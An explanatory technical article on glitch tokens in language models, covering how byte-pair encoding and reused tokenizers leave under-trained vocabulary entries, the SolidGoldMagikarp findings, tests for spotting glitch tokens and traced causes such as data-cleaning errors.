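# Glitch tokens and the under-trained vocabulary entries that reused tokenizers pass on

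## Tokens, vocabularies and embeddings

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally when it appears in the input. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat the string "Mediabestanden", which is Dutch for "media files", and the model returned "hello world". Much larger models can fail in the same way. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera" and got "saysay". *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

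### From text to token IDs

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer, which is a program with its data files, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number, or ID, in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) gives an example from GPT-5's tokenizer, where " the" has the ID 290 and " token" the ID 6602, so " the token" becomes 290, 6602. The model receives these IDs instead of letters, so anything it learns about the spelling of " token" must come indirectly from its training text.

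The spaces inside those quotation marks matter because most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " token" in mid-sentence and "token" at the start of a line are separate entries with separate IDs. Testing for a faulty entry therefore requires the exact string, including any space. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model given "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but when given "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it describes a fort-building game. Tokens in cl100k, the tokenizer OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can also start with a dollar sign or a tab, as in "$PostalCodesNL". Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that adding a space before such a string makes the tokenizer split it differently.

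### How byte-pair encoding leaves fragments behind

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE starts with single characters, counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. The tokenizer saves each join as a merge rule and later applies the rules to new text in the order they were learned.

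Sennrich and colleagues' sample program runs on a text of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Leaving out the end-of-word marker that the program adds, the first four merges are these:

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | low | lower | newest | widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
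| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

(At merge 1 the pair s + t also has a count of 9, and at merge 3 the pair o + w also has 7. The program takes whichever pair it counted first.)

The vocabulary now holds ten letters plus "es", "est", "lo" and "low". But "es" and "lo" no longer occur as tokens in the text, because BPE has merged every "es" into "est" and every "lo" into "low". BPE never removes an entry, so these fragment tokens stay in the vocabulary. A model trained on these four words would get no examples of the token "lo". Yet the tokenizer would still apply the third rule to the word "lot" and split it into "lo" and "t".

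Full-size vocabularies also contain leftover pieces of longer tokens. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) gives the example of "Kentuc", which is no longer used once "Kentucky" exists. GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome", left over from building the username " TheNitromeFan". Sennrich and colleagues had noted the effect in a 2015 footnote about "safeguar", which had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere in their training text. They found no such symbols in their test data, and they left infrequent units out of the translation model's vocabulary anyway. Land and Bartolo found such leftovers in all the models they tested.

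The number of leftover entries depends on the cut-off used. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, ran six current tokenizers over about 171 billion tokens of English web text and compared how often each entry stood alone with how often it became part of a longer one. Among the entries that seldom stood alone by comparison, they excluded those that appear in varied contexts, such as "re" or "import", and counted the rest as leftovers, including " includ" and " delet". Leftovers made up 4% of the English entries in the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and 10% in that of Google's Gemma 3. Because the cut-offs differed between kinds of tokenizer, the overall range is more informative than the ranking of individual tokenizers.

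### Byte tokens, special tokens and unreachable tokens

When BPE starts from characters, a character missing from the tokenizer's training text gets no entry. Most tokenizers now avoid this by starting from bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain letter such as "e" and two to four for other characters; "é" takes two, C3 and A9 in hexadecimal. A vocabulary with an entry for every byte can spell out any text, and the tokenizer falls back on these single-byte entries when nothing longer fits.

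The byte fallback can also add untrained entries to the vocabulary. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values (C0, C1 and F5 to FF) never occur in valid UTF-8, so ordinary text cannot train their tokens. Some vocabularies include only the other 243. Omitting a byte that valid UTF-8 can contain is worse. StarCoder2, an open model for code, has no entry for the byte F1, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokenizer turns that byte into the end-of-text marker. Merging bytes also produces tokens that end in the middle of a character and mean nothing on their own.

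Developers add special tokens by hand as control signals, for instance to mark the end of a text or the start of a user's turn in a chat. These tokens usually bypass the ordinary splitting of text. Many vocabularies also include spare special tokens, deliberately left untrained, so that someone who later adapts the model can assign them without changing the tokenizer. Some markers received unplanned training, probably because programming guides and code repositories mention them in plain text.

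Manually added vocabulary entries can also cause problems. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 emoji entries that are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. An entry is unreachable if decoding it to a string and tokenizing that string again does not return the same ID. Fan and colleagues found 224 unreachable entries among the 32,000 in Llama-2-7B-chat, along with 3 special tokens and 2 entries that do not decode to text. An unreachable token mostly wastes space because typed text cannot produce it, whereas a misspelling can produce a fragment.

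### Embeddings and next-token probabilities

A token's ID selects a row in the model's input embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often in the thousands. Row 6602 is everything the model receives for " token". The model's layers then combine the rows of all the tokens so far into a final list of *d* numbers, $h$, which the model uses to pick the next token.

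For that it uses the output embeddings, a table of the same shape. For each entry $i$ the model multiplies $h$ with that entry's row $u_i$, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is a score, or logit, $z_i = h \cdot u_i$. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three entries with scores of 2, 1 and −1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, and their probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The denominator is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary, including dead entries.

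Repeating a string therefore uses both the input and output embedding tables. Each token's input row has to carry enough information to identify the token, and its output row has to produce the highest score. A fault in either row can make the model output something else, such as "hello world".

Some models use one table for both input and output embeddings, a design known as tied embeddings. Press and Wolf recommended it for an earlier generation of networks in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), and it saves a lot of space in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two tables make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a very small model that keeps them separate, and about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3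 and OLMo 2 do not. The Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more.

The input and output tables learn differently, which matters to anyone who inspects a model's weights. Apart from a general shrinking of weights that many developers apply, training changes an input row only when its token appears in the text, whereas every output row takes part in every prediction. A tied row gets both kinds of change, and those from the output side seem to dominate. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. After aligning the tables, they found that the shared table was closer to the untied model's output table (average similarity 0.72, where 1 is the maximum) than to its input table (0.53). The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the shared table was also closer to the output table in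 a second pair of models.

### Why developers copy a tokenizer and then keep it

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and they often build it from a smaller body of text than the model's training data. Ideally the smaller text is a representative sample of the training data, but nothing ensures this. When a developer reuses a tokenizer from someone else's model, the two texts may have little in common.

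Copying is still a reasonable choice. It saves the work of gathering a representative text and checking the result, and it keeps a new model compatible with data that others have already tokenized and with software that already supports the vocabulary. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a free library, tiktoken. According to *gpt oss*, the documentation of OpenAI's open-weight models, those models use GPT-4o's tokenizer with extra special tokens for a chat format. Other companies have also built on OpenAI's vocabularies. Alibaba's Qwen models extend cl100k to over 150,000 entries, and Llama 3 adds 28,000 to it. A new vocabulary may not shorten the tokenized text by much. Pickled ML computed the best possible vocabularies for some small cases and found that the best existing methods often came within 1% of them, adding that a slightly larger vocabulary makes up for an inefficient one.

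Land and Bartolo found some of the highest numbers of under-trained tokens in models whose developers had reused a large outside tokenizer and then trained from scratch on different text. Building a new tokenizer does not remove the problem, however. *MUTANT* (2025), a recipe for multilingual tokenizers, compares two small Llama-type models whose tokenizers were built from the same text. One tokenizer was ordinary BPE, and the other filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word entries. The model with the ordinary tokenizer had far more tokens whose embeddings were close to those of dummy entries that never occurred in the training data.

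A trained model's weights depend on the vocabulary it was trained with. In GPT-5, ID 6602 stands for " token" only because row 6602 of the embedding table was trained on texts containing " token". If another tokenizer gave that number to a Korean syllable, the model would treat the syllable as the English word. Replacing the whole vocabulary requires learning new embeddings and usually training the rest of the model further. Developers can instead add rows to the end of the table, as Rakuten did when it extended a Mistral model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 entries for Japanese, but the new rows also need training.

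Removing entries is easier. Sun and colleagues removed the leftover fragments from the tokenizers of several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models without retraining. After the normal tokenization, they split each fragment into smaller pieces and rejoined the pieces where a better merge existed. On 10,000 sentences that each contained at least one fragment, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) changed by less than 0.5, from about 9 or 10 for Qwen3-8B. So a vocabulary can be changed after training, at least among the entries that a model hardly uses.

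### "Glitch" describes behaviour, "under-trained" describes cause

Studies identify glitch tokens with tests that differ in strictness. Wu and colleagues count a token only if the model fails to repeat it with each of three prompt wordings. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and they classify it as a glitch token if the model fails any one of these tasks. By this broader test, glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary in each of ten models.

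An under-trained token is one that the model saw rarely or never during training, regardless of how the model now handles it. Land and Bartolo use "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that the token never occurred in training, a term that fits a byte token such as F5.

Under-training is a common cause of glitches, but not the only one. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens that Tang and colleagues found fail only the counting task. A model that receives a word as a single row of numbers has no letters to count, however often the word occurred in training, so this failure is weak evidence of under-training. In Fan and colleagues' spelling test, DeepSeek-V3 spelled "ispiele", the tail of the German word "Beispiele" (examples), as "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". That looks like a garbled "example", and if so, the model had learned roughly what the fragment means without learning its letters.

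Some tokens look under-trained but pass the test. Land and Bartolo ranked the vocabulary of OLMo v1.7 7B by how under-trained each token's embedding looked and tested the top 2%, or 993 tokens. A token failed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every one of several prompts that strongly pushed the model to repeat it. Only 175 of the 993 failed. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found 16 more failures, for a total of 191. The test is deliberately strict about what counts as a failure, and Land and Bartolo warn that a token can pass it and still cause errors elsewhere.

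Glitches depend on the model as well as the vocabulary. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share the same 128,256 vocabulary entries, but Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger. " SolidGoldMagikarp", the string that made the phenomenon known in 2023, fails Land and Bartolo's test in GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but is not among the tokens they confirmed in GPT-2.

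## Recognising a glitch token: the SolidGoldMagikarp case

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published the first large collection of glitch tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), having found them by accident. They were working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, on a method for finding the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. The method searches among input embeddings, so it depends on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To check this, they clustered the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J using k-means, which sorts points into groups and places a centre at the average of each group.

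Many of the groups made sense, but when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each group's centre, they kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These tokens rarely belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest to. The pair first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had the smallest embeddings. They then measured each token's distance from the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J the mean distance is 1.003, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average, and most of the other tokens that close look just as strange. Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it responded as if they had typed "distribute".

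### Screening the whole vocabulary

To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked a model to repeat each string in the vocabulary. They used davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because ChatGPT had no adjustable settings and kept changing. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so that the model should always pick the highest-scoring token. A script compared the answers with the strings, ignoring capitalisation and quotation marks. The model failed to repeat a few thousand of the strings.

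They then gave these suspects to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible. That left 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary, which they divided into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused tokens are often pieces of familiar words. ChatGPT returned "website" for "bsite" and "physics" for "ysics", but it could write the pieces themselves with a little extra prompting. The weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or made davinci-instruct-beta give insulting, sinister or bizarre answers.

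The screening could miss tokens, because the first step dropped any token that davinci-instruct-beta repeated, even if ChatGPT would have failed on it. The boundary between the two groups is also unclear. Rumbelow and Watkins call their definition fuzzy, they later extended the weird list to 141 tokens, and " Leilan" and "aterasu" ended up on both lists.

### What the models did instead of repeating the string

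The failures fall into a few types. In these examples the substitution comes from ChatGPT and the rest from davinci-instruct-beta.

| Symptom | Token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" |
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Misspelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
| Varying answers at temperature 0 | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot." or "You are a banana." |

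Substitutions can be very consistent within one model. According to a post in the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably turned it into "disperse". The poster used such differences to work out which instruction-following model came from which base model. Sometimes the substitute was another glitch token. When asked to repeat "EStreamFrame", davinci-instruct-beta gave "SpaceEngineers". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*) estimate that about 15% of that model's many thousands of answers contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the model repeats without trouble when asked. They found no explanation for this.

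Long glitch tokens often contain shorter ones. For instance, "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" contains "rawdownload" and "reportprint", which are both on the weird list. When asked for such a long string, ChatGPT sometimes wrote the beginning and stopped at the first piece it could not produce. At other times it stopped right after the opening quotation mark.

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same output, but answers to prompts containing glitch tokens can vary. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that the top scores for the next token are almost equal after a glitch token, so tiny rounding errors decide between them. Hosted models also vary slightly on ordinary prompts, so this symptom alone is weak evidence of a glitch token.

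The insults and ominous remarks attracted the most attention but are the hardest symptoms to interpret, because the wording of a prompt can also produce them. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state, and asked for a sentence in that language. The answer began "I am a powerful being". When the commenter sent the same prompt without any tokens, GPT-3 still wrote about a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose.

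A model may also have learned something about a token that it cannot repeat. The same commenter asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", so it had evidently learned what the name refers to. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", which matches the substitution in the table.

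### Repetition by example

GPT-2 and GPT-J are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so they almost never repeated a string when asked. Rumbelow and Watkins instead gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt showed three strings with their copies ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215"), then the token being tested with its copy left blank. The examples covered capitals, digits and a leading space. The researchers ran this three-shot prompt on 85 anomalous tokens, 100 ordinary English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

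| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The model can repeat a nonsense string because the tokenizer cuts it into short, common pieces, which the model has seen many times and copies one after another. The difficulty with " SolidGoldMagikarp" is that it is a single token whose embedding the model has hardly learned to use, not that its spelling is unfamiliar.

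The baselines also determine how much a single failure means. GPT-J copied every word and every nonsense string, so a failure on some other string is suspicious. GPT2-small failed on 18 of 100 ordinary words, so one failure there is weak evidence of a glitch token. GPT2-xl copied half of the anomalous tokens although it uses the same vocabulary as the other two models, so a list of glitch tokens from one model is only a list of candidates to test in another.

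### Why distance from the centre failed as a test

The odd strings had turned up near the centre of GPT-J's embeddings, so measuring distance from the centre seemed a quick way to find glitch tokens without prompting the model. It worked for some tokens in GPT-J and GPT2-small. In GPT2-small, the token closest to the centre is " externalToEVA", at a distance of 1.53 compared with a mean of 3.39.

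GPT2-xl has the opposite pattern. The tokens nearest its centre are among the most common in English, such as "'re", " It" and "been". The farthest is "rawdownload", at a distance of 3.34, compared with a mean of 1.84, and " TheNitrome" and " RandomRedditor" are almost as far out. Applying the GPT-J rule to GPT2-xl would therefore flag common words and miss the glitch tokens.

The rule that glitch tokens lie near the centre is unreliable even in GPT2-small. Four of its 20 farthest tokens, "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable", are on the weird list. Replying to a comment by Gregory Maxwell, the developer behind " gmaxwell", Watkins reported that " gmaxwell" is close to the median distance. He added that anomalous tokens occur at all distances and that common tokens such as "advertisement" can be as near the centre as the strange ones. Rumbelow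 and Watkins had suspected that rarely seen tokens stay close to their random starting values, and that the three models started from different values. That could still be true, but a search would then have to find where each model's untrained rows ended up, which need not be the centre.

The geometry explains why clustering exposed the tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the anomalous tokens seemed to be closer to everything than any other tokens were. A commenter identified this as hubness, in which a few points become near neighbours of very many others as the number of dimensions grows. Points near the centre are the most likely to become hubs.

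GPT-J's figures show roughly how large the effect is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so two ordinary tokens, each 1.003 from the centre of the cloud, are about $\sqrt{1.003^2 + 1.003^2} \approx 1.42$ apart. " SolidGoldMagikarp", 0.063 from the centre, is only about $\sqrt{1.003^2 + 0.063^2} \approx 1.005$ from either of them. A k-means group's centre is the average of its members, so it lies closer to the centre of the cloud than they do. For 50 unrelated tokens, it would be about $1.003/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ from the centre of the cloud, which puts it about 0.16 from " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 0.99 from its own members. Real groups contain related words, so their centres lie further out, but the effect is in the same direction. Hubness thus explains how Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens, but not the misreading, which also occurs in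 GPT2-xl, where the tokens near the centre are common words.

### Can a model be unable to write a token?

Rumbelow and Watkins called some tokens "unspeakable", and two follow-up posts from February 2023 examined whether the output scores could make such tokens literally impossible to produce. A token's score is $h \cdot u_i$, the dot product of the hidden state and the token's output row. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp* points out that if this row is the average of two other rows, the token's score is the average of their two scores. One of those two tokens therefore always scores at least as high, so the averaged token can be chosen at temperature 0 only in a tie. The same limit applies to any row inside the convex hull of the other rows, because it is a weighted average of them.

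To see whether GPT-J's weird tokens lie inside the cloud, the author drew 3 million random values of $h$ and recorded which token scored highest each time. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 weird ones, " SolidGoldMagikarp" among them. In a control run with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times. But the 510 also included 72 of the first 93 vocabulary entries, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks. GPT-J can certainly write letters and digits, so random values of $h$ evidently differ from those that arise in real text. The argument also requires output embeddings, which GPT-J keeps separate from its input embeddings, and the author writes only of "token embeddings" without saying which.

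*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* examines GPT-2's weights. The most direct way for a model to write a token is to produce an $h$ that points along the token's own row, but for some tokens, another token scores higher in that same direction. In GPT2-small, " pione" (a piece of "pioneer") scores higher than " externalTo", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome" in this way. To write such a token, a model would have to produce an $h$ that points slightly away from the token's row, which it has had no practice doing. The post leaves open how many tokens are strictly impossible to write. After adding a term missing from the first calculation, it lists all 33 printable candidates in GPT2-xl as impossible, but a notice at the top reports a code bug and says the true number is probably lower. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is not among the candidates in either size of GPT-2.

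### Where the names came from

Many of the strings are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one post at a time. Watkins said in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* that six of the tokens were the usernames of people in the top ten of the forum's hall of fame. They include SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks and RandomRedditorWithNo. " davidjl" is the start of another member's username. "TPPStreamerBot" was a program that copied a streamer's messages to Reddit during Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that viewers controlled through a chat box.

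Games supplied many of the others. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs of Rocket League, "ForgeModLoader" belongs to a tool for modifying Minecraft, and " Leilan" is a character in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "inventoryQuantity" come from the page code of online shops. Software or a few very active users repeated each of these strings many times, which is enough for BPE to make a token.

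Token IDs provide more clues, because BPE numbers its merges in the order it learns them. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a 2024 post, points out that a fragment with almost the same ID as a longer token probably never occurred outside it. " TheNitrome" is 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, while "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" have the consecutive IDs 40240 to 40242. By contrast, "GoldMagikarp" (42202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453) are far apart, which the post attributes to the tokenizer splitting the username differently in different positions. Comparing IDs requires only the vocabulary file. The post also infers the source of some tokens from their neighbours in the list, but that is less certain, since neighbouring IDs mainly indicate that two pairs were about equally frequent.

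### Competing explanations

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so some tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data. They presented this as a partial explanation, and Rumbelow told Vice it did not account for how strange the results were. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

Maxwell and Peter Todd, another Bitcoin developer whose username is a glitch token, had both been targets of mass harassment on Reddit. Maxwell suggested more specifically that OpenAI might have filtered out that material after building the vocabulary. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the GPT-2 paper mentions no such filtering and that ChatGPT could describe both men. The second objection is weak, because a question about "Gregory Maxwell" does not use the token " gmaxwell". Maxwell then suggested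 that someone might have deleted the spam because it was repetitive, regardless of whom it mentioned. Gwern found it more plausible that Reddit's own deletions had removed the material, but saw little evidence for that either.

Gwern's strongest objection also applies to Rumbelow and Watkins's account. Nothing in the GPT-2 paper suggests that the tokenizer was built from a separate body of text, and the sensible procedure is to build it from the final training data. If OpenAI did so, every token must have occurred in that data, at least as a step in building a longer one. The objection is weaker for later models, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other text.

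Other commenters pointed to GPT-2's tied embeddings, which use the same row for a token's input and output, so the output side of training changes the row even if the token never occurs in the text. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 10,000 training steps, the input rows of OLMo-1B, which has untied embeddings, had barely moved from their starting values, while its output rows had moved a long way. A glitch token's row in GPT-2 therefore probably reflects mostly how the model avoids outputting the token, and the model uses that same row when the token appears in its input. Tying does not explain the distance patterns, though, since GPT2-small and GPT2-xl both have tied embeddings but opposite patterns, and GPT-J, which has untied embeddings, resembles GPT2-small.

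### The patch, and signs to check

On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins reported that ChatGPT no longer seemed to fail on the tokens. OpenAI had apparently changed it overnight, but the GPT-3 models on its developer site still misbehaved. Some symptoms had changed even earlier. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers", a couple of weeks later answered "406", and then stalled. Records of a glitch should therefore include the model version and the date.

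The following checks help to separate a glitch token from an ordinary error:

1. Look up the token IDs. The suspect string should be a single token or contain one. Dropping the leading space does not always give a clean comparison, because " SolidGoldMagikarp" without its space becomes "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", and "GoldMagikarp" is also on the weird list.
2. Change one letter. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182". An ordinary misunderstanding would usually survive such a small change.
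3. Reword the request. Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve versions. A failure in only one of them is more likely to be a problem with the prompt.
4. Test ordinary words and random strings in the same prompt. If the model often fails on those too, the failure shows little about the token.
5. Compare the wrong answer with the string. "Website" for "bsite" suggests a word piece that the model has learned only as part of a longer word. "Distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" has nothing in common with the string, which is much stronger evidence of a glitch.
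6. If the answer is eerie or hostile, send the prompt again without the token. If the tone stays the same, it comes from the prompt.
7. Repeat the request at temperature 0. Varying answers add some support to the other signs, but steady answers do not clear a token, since "distribute" came back reliably.

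## Tracing a bad vocabulary entry to its cause

An entry becomes under-trained when BPE, or a person editing the vocabulary, creates it and it then hardly ever appears in the model's tokenized training text. Outsiders can only guess how both steps happened for " SolidGoldMagikarp", because OpenAI has not published the text used to train GPT-2 and its tokenizer. The text used to train StarCoder2's tokenizer is public, so Land and Bartolo could look up where its odd entries came from.

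### A single document can create entries

Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained StarCoder2 tokens to just three documents. The first shows how long a Java variable name can be by repeating garbled placeholder Latin, "Loremipumdolorsitamet" and so on, with no break between copies. One of the resulting tokens therefore starts with "ittr", the end of one copy, and continues into the next. The second document contains base-64 strings, which are binary data written as letters and digits, and produced "BjKPZFq". The third is the source code of a Wordle game that sorts its solutions by dialect, and produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German.

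A string repeated within one file can become a single token because BPE counts pairs over the whole text and ignores how many documents they come from. Suppose a file repeats a 64-character string 1,000 times. Every pair of neighbours in the string has a count of at least 1,000. In ordinary text, counts fall as tokens grow, because a piece such as "est" has many different neighbours. But each piece of the repeated string always has the same neighbour, so the count is still 1,000 after every merge. Once a count of 1,000 is high enough for a pair to be merged, BPE keeps joining pieces until the whole string is one token, and the intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary.

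The same file contributes almost nothing to the model's training. Its 64,000 characters are now only 1,000 tokens, while *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports a training set of over 900 billion tokens. Those 1,000 tokens are also adjacent, so the model processes them in one or a few training steps. The file may not have reached training at all, since cleaning, filtering and subsampling reduced 67.5 terabytes of raw data to 3 terabytes.

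A small sample can also leave entries out. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, reports that three of its own tokenizers lacked some byte values because the BPE software started only from bytes that occurred in its sample. StarCoder2 probably lacks the byte F1 for the same reason, since Unicode has not yet assigned any character whose UTF-8 encoding starts with F1.

### Tokenizer text that differs from the training text

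GPT-NeoX 20B's tokenizer is a good test of this cause because its developers built it from the Pile, the same open dataset on which they trained the model. Land and Bartolo tested the model's 993 most suspicious tokens, and only 10 failed their repetition test. Pythia 6.7B, also trained on the Pile with a very similar tokenizer, had 14 failures. OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on other text, had 175. Pythia and OLMo are almost the same size, so the different training text is the most likely reason for the gap. Models that use GPT-2's tokenizer show the same trend, with 67 of 999 candidates failing in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J.

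Under-trained entries are often clues to what kind of text the model's training data lacked. Gemma's include German words spelled with "ſ", an old form of "s", and translations of "stock photos" into several languages. This suggests that the tokenizer was trained on more old books and image-library pages than the model was.

Rare entries are the most useful for tracing a vocabulary to its training data, because common strings become tokens whichever datasets the developer chose. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines whether a vocabulary can reveal that its developer used a particular dataset. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2026) also recovered such information from the tokenizers of current models. If rare entries depend on particular datasets, they are also the entries most likely to go unused when a developer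 trains a model on different data.

### Fragments

Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text does not prevent under-trained fragments. In GPT-NeoX, "FFIRMED", evidently the tail of "AFFIRMED", fails most consistently. The tokens " taxp" and " affidav" also fail, and they look like pieces of "taxpayer" and "affidavit", which are common in the US court opinions in the Pile.

A tokenizer may need a glitch token to build other tokens. Tang and colleagues found that "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from it. When they deleted the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three tokens and the model began to fail on that word too.

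### Text cleaned in two different ways

Windows traditionally ends a line with a carriage return (written \r) and a line feed (\n), while Linux uses only the line feed. If a developer removes carriage returns from the training text but not from the tokenizer's text, the vocabulary gets entries that never occur in training. The main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral's vocabulary is punctuation that ends in a carriage return, such as "});\r" from the end of a line of code. In GPT-2, every ASCII control character except the line feed looks untrained, including the carriage return and the tab. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI normalised the training text in a way that nobody applies to users' input. If so, someone who pastes code from a Windows editor could send the model untrained tokens without noticing.

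Other cleaning errors also produce bad entries. Yi 9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has the entries "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a line break written as "\n" lost its backslash. Cohere's Command R models have entries made of the English flag emoji and some invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced these to an open-source program for reading Wikipedia pages, which converted pictures of flags into emoji. The program's maintainers have released a fix, but other developers may have used the same program. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) attributes anomalous entries to noisy data, encoding errors and inconsistent preprocessing, and warns that they persist through training and deployment.

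### Characters added by hand

BPE creates entries only for frequent pairs, but people can also add characters by hand, including ones that nobody uses. The entries that Alibaba added to cl100k for its Qwen models include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables such as "읤", which is valid but does not occur in normal text. Unicode contains all 11,172 syllables that can be formed from the modern Korean letters, so copying the whole list brings in many that Koreans never write. Mistral's vocabulary has a letter of the Limbu script, used in Nepal and India, and a character from a range that Unicode leaves for private use. Both are consistently among its least trained entries and may have come from a similar list.

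Additions can also conflict with the tokenizer's existing rules, as with Command R's 1,400 unreachable emoji. Land and Bartolo found that configuration errors were particularly common where someone had added a custom vocabulary to an existing one.

### What training does to an unused input row

Whatever the cause, the embedding tables end up with a row for a token that seldom or never occurs in training. Each training step computes the gradient of the model's error, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a token never appears in the training text, the gradient for its input row is always exactly zero, so the row keeps its random starting value unless something else changes it.

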